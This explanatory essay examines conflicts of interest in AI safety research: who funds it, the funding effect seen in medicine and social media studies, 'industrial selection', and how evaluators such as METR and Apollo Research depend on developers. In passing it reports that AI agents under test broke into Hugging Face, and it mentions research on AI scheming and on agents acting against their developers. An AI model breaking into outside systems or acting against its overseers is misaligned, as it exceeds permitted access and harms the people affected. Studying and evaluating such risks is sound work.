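# Conflicts of interest when investors fund safety research on products they sell

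## What a conflict of interest is, and who pays for AI safety research

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) pay for much of the research on its dangers. Private donors pay for much of the rest, and some of them own shares in the same companies. Suppose an investor owns shares in a developer, a company that builds and sells AI models, and pays a research group to test whether the developer's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the group finds that it could, the developer may have to postpone the sale, and the shares may fall. The investor has a conflict of interest because one possible result of the test could lose them money. This is true even if nobody does anything wrong, the investor badly wants to know the truth, and the researchers report exactly what they find.

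The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a conflict as "a set of conditions" in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is anything else the person stands to gain or lose, most often money. In *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, Spevick (2003) applied the definition to university research with industry sponsors and asked whether the sponsors would begin to set the research agenda.

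In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, loosened Thompson's wording. Under its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict exists if circumstances create a risk of undue influence, without proof that judgement in such circumstances usually goes wrong. In AI safety research, the primary interest is accurate findings about risk. The secondary interests include sales, share value, future grants and continued access to a company's models.

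A conflict of interest in this sense exists whether or not the money sways anyone. The committee calls the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". So honest people often have conflicts of interest, and a critic can point one out without proving that any result is wrong.

People who are told they have a conflict often take offence, and tend to reply either that they would never let money affect their work or that readers should judge the results and ignore the finances. The committee answers the first reply by saying that outsiders can almost never establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. As for the second, many of the people affected by a result cannot judge it, and the experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on both sides. This last point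 applies quite strongly to AI, because whoever tests a model chooses the tasks, the number of attempts, how much help the model gets and what score counts as dangerous, and a competent researcher could defend several options for each.

Unlike a conflict of interest, bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement, and it can arise when no money is involved. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, one team of researchers has warned of bias in the study of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. Much of that work comes from a small, close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and its members may read too much into odd behaviour. If a gift or a shareholding does distort a finding, the committee no longer treats the matter mainly as a conflict of interest but as an offence, such as scientific misconduct or taking a kickback, which calls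 for different procedures.

A strong opinion about the question under study is not a conflict of interest either. A researcher may have believed for twenty years that AI will end badly, or that it will not, but holding that belief brings no gain by itself. Reputation is a harder case, because the committee counts recognition and professional advancement as secondary interests, and a researcher whose standing rests on a prediction could lose that standing if the prediction fails. Most policies still concentrate on money. The committee's reason is that officials can measure money and so regulate it more fairly, not that money corrupts more than fame does.

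Some hard choices involve no secondary interest. An evaluator (a person or body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices) may discover a dangerous flaw and have to choose between warning the public and keeping the details from people who would exploit them. Both aims are primary interests, so no rule about money would settle the choice. The committee calls such a dilemma a conflict of obligation.

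Transformer's article describes the friendships, marriages and grants that link AI companies, funders and researchers, and concludes that they create at least "the appearance of conflicts of interest". That phrase is common but confusing, and the committee argues against policies that separate apparent conflicts from actual ones. The distinction suggests that a conflict becomes real only when somebody gives in to it, and it also lets critics make loose accusations about proper conduct. It is more useful to ask whether a tie creates a risk to judgement and, if so, how large that risk is.

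### How severe a conflict is

The committee judges the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. It assesses each with three questions, and two invented cases show how the questions apply.

In the mild case, a developer gives a university group $2,000 of free use of its model. The group runs the model through a public test that many others also run, and posts its code and every answer. In the severe case, the head of a small evaluation firm has much of their savings in a developer's shares, and the firm has worked for that developer for three years. The firm now designs a private test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer will rely on the result to decide whether to release the model.

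| Question | Free credits for a public test | Shareholder who judges a release |
|---|---|---|
| What is the secondary interest worth? | $2,000 of credits | A large part of one person's savings |
| How long and close is the relationship? | A single gift | Three years of contracts, plus shares |
| How much discretion does the evaluator have? | Little, since the tasks and scoring are fixed | Almost total |
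| How valuable is the primary interest? | An accurate score on a known skill | An accurate answer about mass casualties |
| How far would the consequences reach? | One line in a published ranking | Anyone whom misuse of the model could harm |
| Who can hold the evaluator to account? | Any group that repeats the test | Nobody outside the two firms |

Even the mild case carries some risk. The committee notes that small gifts can sway decisions, sometimes without the recipient's knowledge. Shares deserve particular suspicion because their value can depend on the finding. The committee gives the example of equity in a small biotechnology company, which can soar or become worthless on the results of one clinical trial. The investor in the opening example could fall anywhere between the two columns, depending on how much of their wealth is at stake, who designs the test and who decides whether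 to publish the results.

Even a serious conflict of interest may be worth tolerating. The committee would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design its first trial, because nobody else knows enough to run the trial safely. AI developers can similarly argue that nobody else knows their systems as well as their own engineers do.

### Four relations between payer and product

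Conflicts of interest in AI safety research arise from four relations between the payer and the product.

- A company studies its own product. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish research on the safety of the kinds of model they sell.
- A company pays or supplies an outside evaluator. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), three of their researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.
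- A shareholder in the company gives money to researchers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a grant programme on AI risks, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of its four areas.
- A researcher sells the remedy for the risk. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (2026), work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for a fee. The paper recommends more testing and auditing, and its conflict-of-interest statement acknowledges that this could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides".

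One piece of work can involve more than one of these. Philanthropy pays Redwood's salaries, but the Hugging Face investigation also depended on access that OpenAI chose to grant. Access is a secondary interest, much like a fee, because the company can withhold it next time.

### Who pays, and how much

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking, reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. A single grant to Resolution, a new alignment research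 organisation, is worth $160 million, nearly as much as the 2024 total. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

Other donors gave far less in 2025. Rough public estimates put Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at about $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer, could change the ranking. TNW reports that it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That total covers all its causes, including disease research, so only part of it will go to AI safety.

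Developers also pay outsiders directly, in smaller amounts. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million for independent research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Business Today (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs the programme through its existing grant process. OpenAI argued that in many kinds of inquiry, companies have no special advantage, and that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. The grant is less than a hundredth of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. These figures exclude what developers spend on their own safety staff.

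Much more money may be coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive about $37 billion. TNW infers that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink too. This forecast concerns future donations and applies less well to Coefficient's past giving, most of which came from Facebook.

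Private money dominates partly because the work is expensive. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and a typical doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, but Coefficient says it encourages its grantees to plan for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, which many university departments could not match.

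Access matters at least as much. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) names data, computing power and skilled staff as the three resources that large technology companies command. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that, unlike in most other global scientific problems, the industry that regulators might restrain also produces and controls the evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what outsiders lack, including users' conversations with the models, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Even some employees of AI developers told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

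Governments have not filled the gap. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. Berger also said that philanthropy can act before governments are ready to regulate, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Berger has an interest in promoting philanthropy, but the argument does not depend on Berger's motives. Redwood was available to call on in July because a donor had funded it.

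### The companies' share of the research

Strauss and colleagues offer the best count of how much published safety work the companies produce. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. Using keyword searches and an OpenAI model as a classifier, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 were corporate, about a third, and 795 were academic. The team then split the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a company with two of four authors got half a paper. By that count, the companies produced 255 papers, or 37 per cent of the total, and the universities produced 438.

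Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each cited far more for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across generative AI research as a whole, the five companies wrote about 30 per cent of the papers in the sample but received 60 per cent of the citations.

These shares cover only eleven institutions. The sample excludes nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, Chinese companies, and all but six universities. It also misses some corporate work, because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website and left out the safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with new models. A larger problem is that the shares are based on who employs the researchers, not who funds them. A professor's paper counts as academic even if a developer funded it, so the companies' share of the authorship may well understate their share of the funding.

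Strauss and colleagues, who were funded by three charitable foundations, also looked at the papers' topics. Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of their generative AI papers deal with actual use in high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from companies. On accuracy, which covers made-up facts and coding errors, universities published 28 and companies 24, even though universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Customers notice inaccuracy, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if commercial interest guided the choice of topic.

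However, the numbers are small, and the universities did not do much better, with 6 per cent of their papers dealing with the same high-risk areas. The companies gave safety and reliability a larger share of their papers than the universities did, 16 per cent against 12. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also point to a school of thought that puts catastrophic future risks first and spread from the companies into universities. The shortage of data on how people use these systems would hold back researchers with no stake in any AI company just as much.

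## How a funder's money changes research when nobody lies

Sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. The effect does not depend on suppressing or distorting evidence, though some sponsors have done so. Money also influences which questions researchers ask, who gets to answer them, how they design their studies, which results they publish and who sees the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* traces these influences through the history of tobacco, oil, soft drinks and social media, and argues that most involve no fraud.

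### From the question to the data

A company whose product does harm can pay for sound research on other causes of the same harm. Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on inactivity as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, so every one of these studies could be correct, but together they drew attention away from sugar and cigarettes. Google, Facebook and Twitter have funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories. Such studies concentrate on what users do and leave aside how the platforms decide what users see.

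AI developers also have reasons to prefer some safety questions to others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one concerned better ways of using human feedback in training, which also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. None concerned the dangers of several AI systems interacting or ways to limit the damage from a model whose aims are wrong. Profit is only one possible explanation. Training with human feedback worked, and companies keep some safety research private to avoid helping attackers or competitors. The count is also more than two years old.

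Small decisions in the design of a study can determine its answer. In 2010 Facebook researchers reported benefits to users' well-being using a lenient threshold, which accepted any result that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten. A later study of the 2020 US election, by academics and researchers at Meta (Facebook's owner), found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than two times in a hundred, so the result would have passed the 2010 threshold. But the team was testing many outcomes and therefore applied a stricter standard, under which the result was not significant.

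The comparison is a little unfair, since the two papers are fourteen years apart and a stricter standard is good practice when testing many outcomes at once. Still, the looser standard made a benefit easier to find, and the stricter one made a harm harder to find. Short studies can also miss harms. Many experiments ask people to give up a social network for a few weeks, but depression or extremism may take years to develop and is unlikely to disappear that quickly.

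Company researchers usually need their employer's approval to publish. Meta has published work suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote, all of which may be true. Facebook employees also reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several accounts, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* identified no published Facebook study of a measure that had failed. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the ban was the company's first attempt or the only one of many that seemed to work.

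Asbestos firms and Exxon went much further, keeping quiet about serious dangers that their own people had found. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect the children's privacy.

Finally, a company can decide who gets its data. For the 2020 election research, two academics who already had ties to Meta led the outside team, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The observer who oversaw the project called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. The journal's reviewers and editors did not know about these measures. AI developers have similar power over outsiders who need access to their models.

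Only a few of these practices require wrongdoing. Hiding a known danger and destroying evidence are wrong by any standard, but researchers routinely choose topics, pick statistical thresholds, leave dull results unpublished and share data with people they trust. A rule against misconduct would not cover these choices.

### Industrial selection

A funder can also change research by choosing which researchers to pay, without interfering in their work. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a disaster in heart medicine. Around 1980, many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead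 counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks rather than years, cost far less and made the drugs look good.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal, and became the kind of researcher who writes textbooks and advises regulators. Before long, even researchers without industry money were testing the drugs by counting heartbeats. Then in 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Estimates of the number of people they killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

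Morganroth had recommended the same methods before taking any company's money. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies could find honest people who already held convenient views and help them do more work, without needing to corrupt anyone. They call this industrial selection. The cancelled contracts are the hardest part to excuse, because by then a researcher the companies were paying had found a danger.

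To test whether selection alone could have this effect, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whom money cannot sway.

1. Patients recover 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it, so no treatment is the better choice. The researchers do not know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of their colleagues.
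3. Researchers measure success differently. The program draws each person's success rates at random from a bell curve around the true rates, so some honest methods make the drug look better than no treatment.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves, with a probability of 2 per cent per round. The newcomer copies somebody's method, and the chance of copying a given person equals that person's share of all the trials.
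5. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above a threshold, for example 48 per cent.

Even without the company's money, the community sometimes wrongly settles on the drug if researchers' methods vary enough. The money makes this mistake more common, especially when grants are larger. If everyone uses the same method, the money doesn't have this effect, because the company can't choose between researchers based on their methods.

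Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funds productive researchers. If the agency counts trials that the company paid for, it gives more money to the researchers whom the company already favours, and the community does worse than with no agency. The community does considerably better if the agency ignores those trials. So independent funding is a remedy only if the people who award it disregard work that a sponsor paid for.

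The simulation shows that selection can mislead honest people, but not how often it does. The simulated researchers accept each other's results and never argue about methods. Cardiologists did argue about them, and some with industry funding helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were harmful.

### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much a funder's choice of which groups to support could change the overall findings of AI safety research. Suppose ten groups test AI models for dangerous abilities, and each completes ten studies. Five groups ask each model a fixed list of questions and find harm in 20 per cent of their studies. The other five let skilled testers search for weeks and find harm in 60 per cent. A developer then funds the groups that use fixed lists, which triples their output. If every group keeps finding harm at the same rate, the share of all studies that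 find harm falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

| | Question list | Long search | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies before funding | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Studies that find harm | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Studies after funding | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Studies that find harm | 30 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 60 (30%) |

The share of studies that find harm falls from 40 to 30 per cent, although nobody has altered a result or changed a method. The effect can also grow over time. Three quarters of the studies now use the question list. If newcomers learn each method in proportion to the number of studies that use it, three quarters of the groups will eventually use the list too. If the funding continues, 24 per cent of studies would then find harm.

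The example doesn't show which method is right. The question list may miss real dangers, or the long search may count some answers as dangerous that anyone could find in a library. If the long search is the faulty method, the developer's money has moved the average closer to the truth, but only by luck, because the developer chose the groups for their findings, not their accuracy. A donor who fears AI could fund the long-search groups instead, and tripling their output would raise the share to 50 per cent.

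A careful reader can correct for much of the bias by sorting the studies by method rather than just counting their conclusions, because the rates of 20 and 60 per cent stay the same. This works only if the papers describe their methods fully.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on the funding effect, because thousands of trials address similar questions and many list their sponsors. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues collected 75 papers for *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

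Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 sponsored studies in 100 would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83).

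The usual quality checks would not have warned a reader. Lundh's team found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The cause must therefore lie partly in things these checks do not cover. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists the team's possible explanations, including the framing of the question and "spin" in the conclusions.

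The review rates its evidence as moderate in quality on whether products worked and low on the studies' conclusions, though its senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence "definitive". On harms, the subject closest to AI safety, it could combine only four papers. Their combined ratio is 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsors' studies are more reassuring.

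A ratio between two groups of studies cannot prove that sponsorship causes the difference, because companies might pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this objection by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A February 2024 draft estimated that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own maker or marketer sponsored the trial.

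According to HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker, Wyeth, had funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Better drugs cannot explain that gap, because both groups of trials compared the same two drugs. Oostrom could not explain the overall difference by the length of the trials, the doses or the kinds of patient either, though selective publication was important. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the Cochrane ratios, but it comes from one branch of medicine.

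### Evidence from social media research

Technology has no equivalent of these drug trials, so researchers have mostly counted ties between scientists and companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful count, and follows the same four researchers' *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. It covers 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, the researchers looked for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment there, or joint work with the companies' staff. They counted ties within the period covered by each journal's disclosure policy, which is three to five years.

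By this measure, 49 per cent of the articles had at least one author with a tie that the journal's rules covered. Only 20 per cent included enough information for a reader to identify a tie. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had an author with such a tie.

The articles' editors and reviewers often had ties as well. Academic editors with recent industry ties handled about a third of the articles for which the team could identify an academic editor. Of 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30 per cent had recent ties. The team assumed that anonymous reviewers were similar and estimated that about 80 per cent of all the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain than the 49 per cent, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who do not.

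The team also sorted the articles into five topics. In three of them (mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks), the share with industry ties was about what one would expect by chance. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring to study their users' behaviour rather than their own designs, but the data cannot show whether the companies changed what researchers study or supported people who were already interested in misinformation.

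The most common kind of tie was joint work. Someone who wrote a single article with a Microsoft employee three years earlier would count, even if the new article is about Twitter and no money changed hands. But the team also missed a great deal of funding. Public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which, according to editors' CVs, a company had funded them. Outsiders cannot easily recheck the count because the team withheld the data to avoid identifying individuals.

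Company support went to a small group. Only 21 per cent of authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total support, measured in years of funding or joint work with each company. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had ties. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who are already famous. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether authors with ties reach more favourable conclusions about the companies, so their study is much better evidence of who does the research than of whether the findings are wrong.

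### Does this apply to AI safety research?

Industrial selection requires researchers who disagree about methods, a career system that rewards output, and a funder who can choose which researchers to support. AI safety research has all three. Evaluators disagree about how to test for almost any danger, publications and citations help researchers get jobs and grants, and a few developers and donors supply much of the money. Industrial selection therefore very probably occurs in AI safety research to some extent.

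The direction of funding bias is harder to predict in AI safety than in medicine, where a sponsor nearly always wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI developer gains from reassuring results about its newest model, but it also gains from a reputation for taking danger seriously, which Delaney and colleagues expect to attract staff and customers. One of the 80 papers in their survey was in a category of research that deliberately produces deception or other worrying behaviour in AI models. Donors who expect catastrophe may favour methods that tend to find danger. These pressures could partly cancel out, or each could dominate in a different area of the field, so the medical ratio of 1.27 cannot be used as an estimate for AI.

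Researchers have counted industry ties in AI research as a whole, and their results depend heavily on how they define a tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading conferences and found that 10 per cent of those from 2018 to 2022 named industry funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at where authors worked. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, about 28 per cent had an author at a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Bosten and Kleinberg left the effect of these ties on findings to future work.

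Strauss and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues measured which topics safety research covers. Neither team compared what company-funded and independent researchers found when they studied the same danger, and no published study seems to have done so. The claim that funding has biased the findings of AI safety research therefore rests on an analogy with other fields and a plausible mechanism, and the claim that the findings are unbiased is no better supported.

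Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method to estimate whether funding affects the conclusions of AI safety research, and in which direction. This would take many comparisons in which groups with different funders test the same version of the same model for the same danger, and someone who does not know who paid classifies their conclusions as alarming or reassuring. The groups would need to choose their own methods, because funding might act through those choices. They would also have to publish every result, and developers would have to give them all the same access, including groups whose methods the developers dislike.

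## Evaluators who depend on the company they assess

An outside evaluator can depend on a developer for fees, grants or access. A fee pays for a particular job, such as testing a model before its release. A grant supports an organisation or a line of research without buying a particular result. Access means what only the developer can supply: unreleased models, internal records, time with its staff, and permission to publish what the evaluator learns. It also includes free use of the company's models, which might otherwise cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

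Two of the best-known evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, refuses money from these companies but uses their models without charge. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, asks developers to pay the market rate.

### How each kind of dependence works

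An evaluator who charges fees wants to be hired again. Without threatening anyone, the developer can give next year's contract to a firm whose methods it prefers. This is the same industrial selection that happened with cardiologists, now applied to evaluation firms. Paying a flat fee whatever the result doesn't prevent it, because the evaluator's next contract may still depend on what the current test finds.

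Grants influence evaluators more slowly. A group that wins a grant from a company hires people, and needs new funding for their salaries when the grant ends. It may therefore propose work the company is likely to support, and drop a project that would embarrass the company, without the company ever seeing a draft.

Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, but it can look for another. If a developer withdraws access, the evaluator can no longer test that developer's unreleased models, and no donor can restore that access. A company that chooses which records to share also limits what the evaluator can discover, however independent the evaluator is. If the company must approve what is published, it can object after the evaluator has done the work.

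An evaluator may have unselfish reasons for wanting to be invited back. Next year's model may be more dangerous than this year's, so an evaluator could reasonably decide that softening one paragraph now is worth it to see the next model. But the same decision also protects the evaluator's standing and future projects. Readers can't tell which reason motivated the decision, and the evaluator may not be able to either.

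These relationships can be close. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews, tests and other assessments involving Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, and three involving OpenAI, not counting the Hugging Face review. If METR kept to its policy, it was not paid for any of them, but they still count as a serious tie under the Institute of Medicine's test, which is based on how long and close a relationship is.

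### Two opposed policies

METR publishes its rules on funding and a short summary of its conflict policy. In those rules, "frontier" companies are those that build the most advanced models. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains Apollo Research's rules.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Has accepted no funding from AI companies | Generally asks for fair market value |
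| Payment that depends on the findings | Does not arise | Refuses it |
| Grants, donations and investments | Refuses donations by, or at the direction of, frontier-company employees | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Free use of models | Accepts "significant free tokens" | Not covered in the published clauses |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports | Recuses them from that evaluation |
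| Misleading results | Makes accuracy and impartiality its highest priority | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research |

Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models.

Apollo needs its ban on contingent payment because it charges fees. The ban prevents a developer from paying more for a clean result, but not from taking its business elsewhere if it dislikes the result. Without Apollo's ban on other grants and investments, a developer could get around the first ban by paying a modest fee for the test and making a generous donation the following month.

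METR's rule on donations is broader in one respect because it covers individual employees as well as companies. The phrase "at the direction of" also bars employees from having someone else send the money. It may not bar them from giving to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR does receive money from such funds. Neither policy, as published, mentions outside investors who own shares in the developers.

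Apollo's published rule on staff is the clearer of the two. Recusal keeps a shareholder out of the test, whereas under disclosure the shareholder still takes part and readers only learn of it. Recusal is weaker if the shareholder runs the organisation, because colleagues will know what their boss owns.

Getting rid of shares can also be slow. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and held equity in it. Barnes has described having to wait before selling it, because OpenAI allowed sales only intermittently and did not let Barnes donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of any OpenAI equity. The pledge greatly reduced the conflict, but Barnes still stood to gain from the remaining fifth until the sale.

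The case for METR's policy of refusing payment from frontier companies is that a developer cannot punish a bad finding by cutting the evaluator's budget. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* links the policy to independence and trust. METR adds that independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising, whereas a paying client usually chooses both the evaluator and the question. Even with this policy, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

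Somebody has to pay evaluators, and Apollo argues that they should be paid fairly and that their field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* supports part of this, calling philanthropy too unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments that AI now needs. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent bodies as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with requests from companies and governments.

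Fees have two further advantages. A contract can specify the evaluator's access, and the evaluator can enforce it, whereas a company can withdraw access it gives for free. Fees also make evaluators less dependent on donors, who can select evaluators just as companies can. If a handful of philanthropists pay for nearly all independent testing, their opinions about AI determine who gets to do it.

Few evaluators are as well known or as attractive to donors as METR, so its $71 million does not refute Apollo's argument. But that argument is only a reason to give evaluators more money, not to have each one negotiate its pay with the company it is about to judge. Apollo seems to agree, since it describes its fees as an interim arrangement and says "other mechanisms may be promising". On money alone, METR's policy offers better protection, but its advantage is smaller than it looks because both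 organisations still need the developer to give them access.

### Does criticism cost an evaluator its access?

METR's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are a natural place to look for evidence of whether developers punish criticism. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought the argument overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research.

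Anthropic kept working with METR after METR gave it a plainly negative review. In September METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and in October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

This is one case, and a fairly comfortable one for the company, because METR faulted the quality of an argument, which Anthropic could improve in the next edition. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to sell would hurt the company far more, and the public record has no equally clear example of how a developer treats an evaluator after such a finding. One project can also depend on another. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared some of the non-public evidence with METR during other collaborations. An evaluator that fell out with a company over one report could therefore lose the evidence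 it needed for several.

Access also affects what evaluators say in public. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff should base any comments on developers on public information alone. They may make specific points, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that one company has nothing close to a certain capability. Even "we don't have access to that" counts as a possible slip, because it reveals something by exclusion. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they may prevent the people best placed to notice that a company is refusing access from saying so.

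The terms used to be much worse. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and asked people not to call the work an audit. Some evaluators now publish reports independently of the developers. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, has done so for its pre-release assessments, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers can therefore accept less control over publication than they once demanded.

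### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) inside the leading companies could act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and private information, such as how staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this access let METR estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

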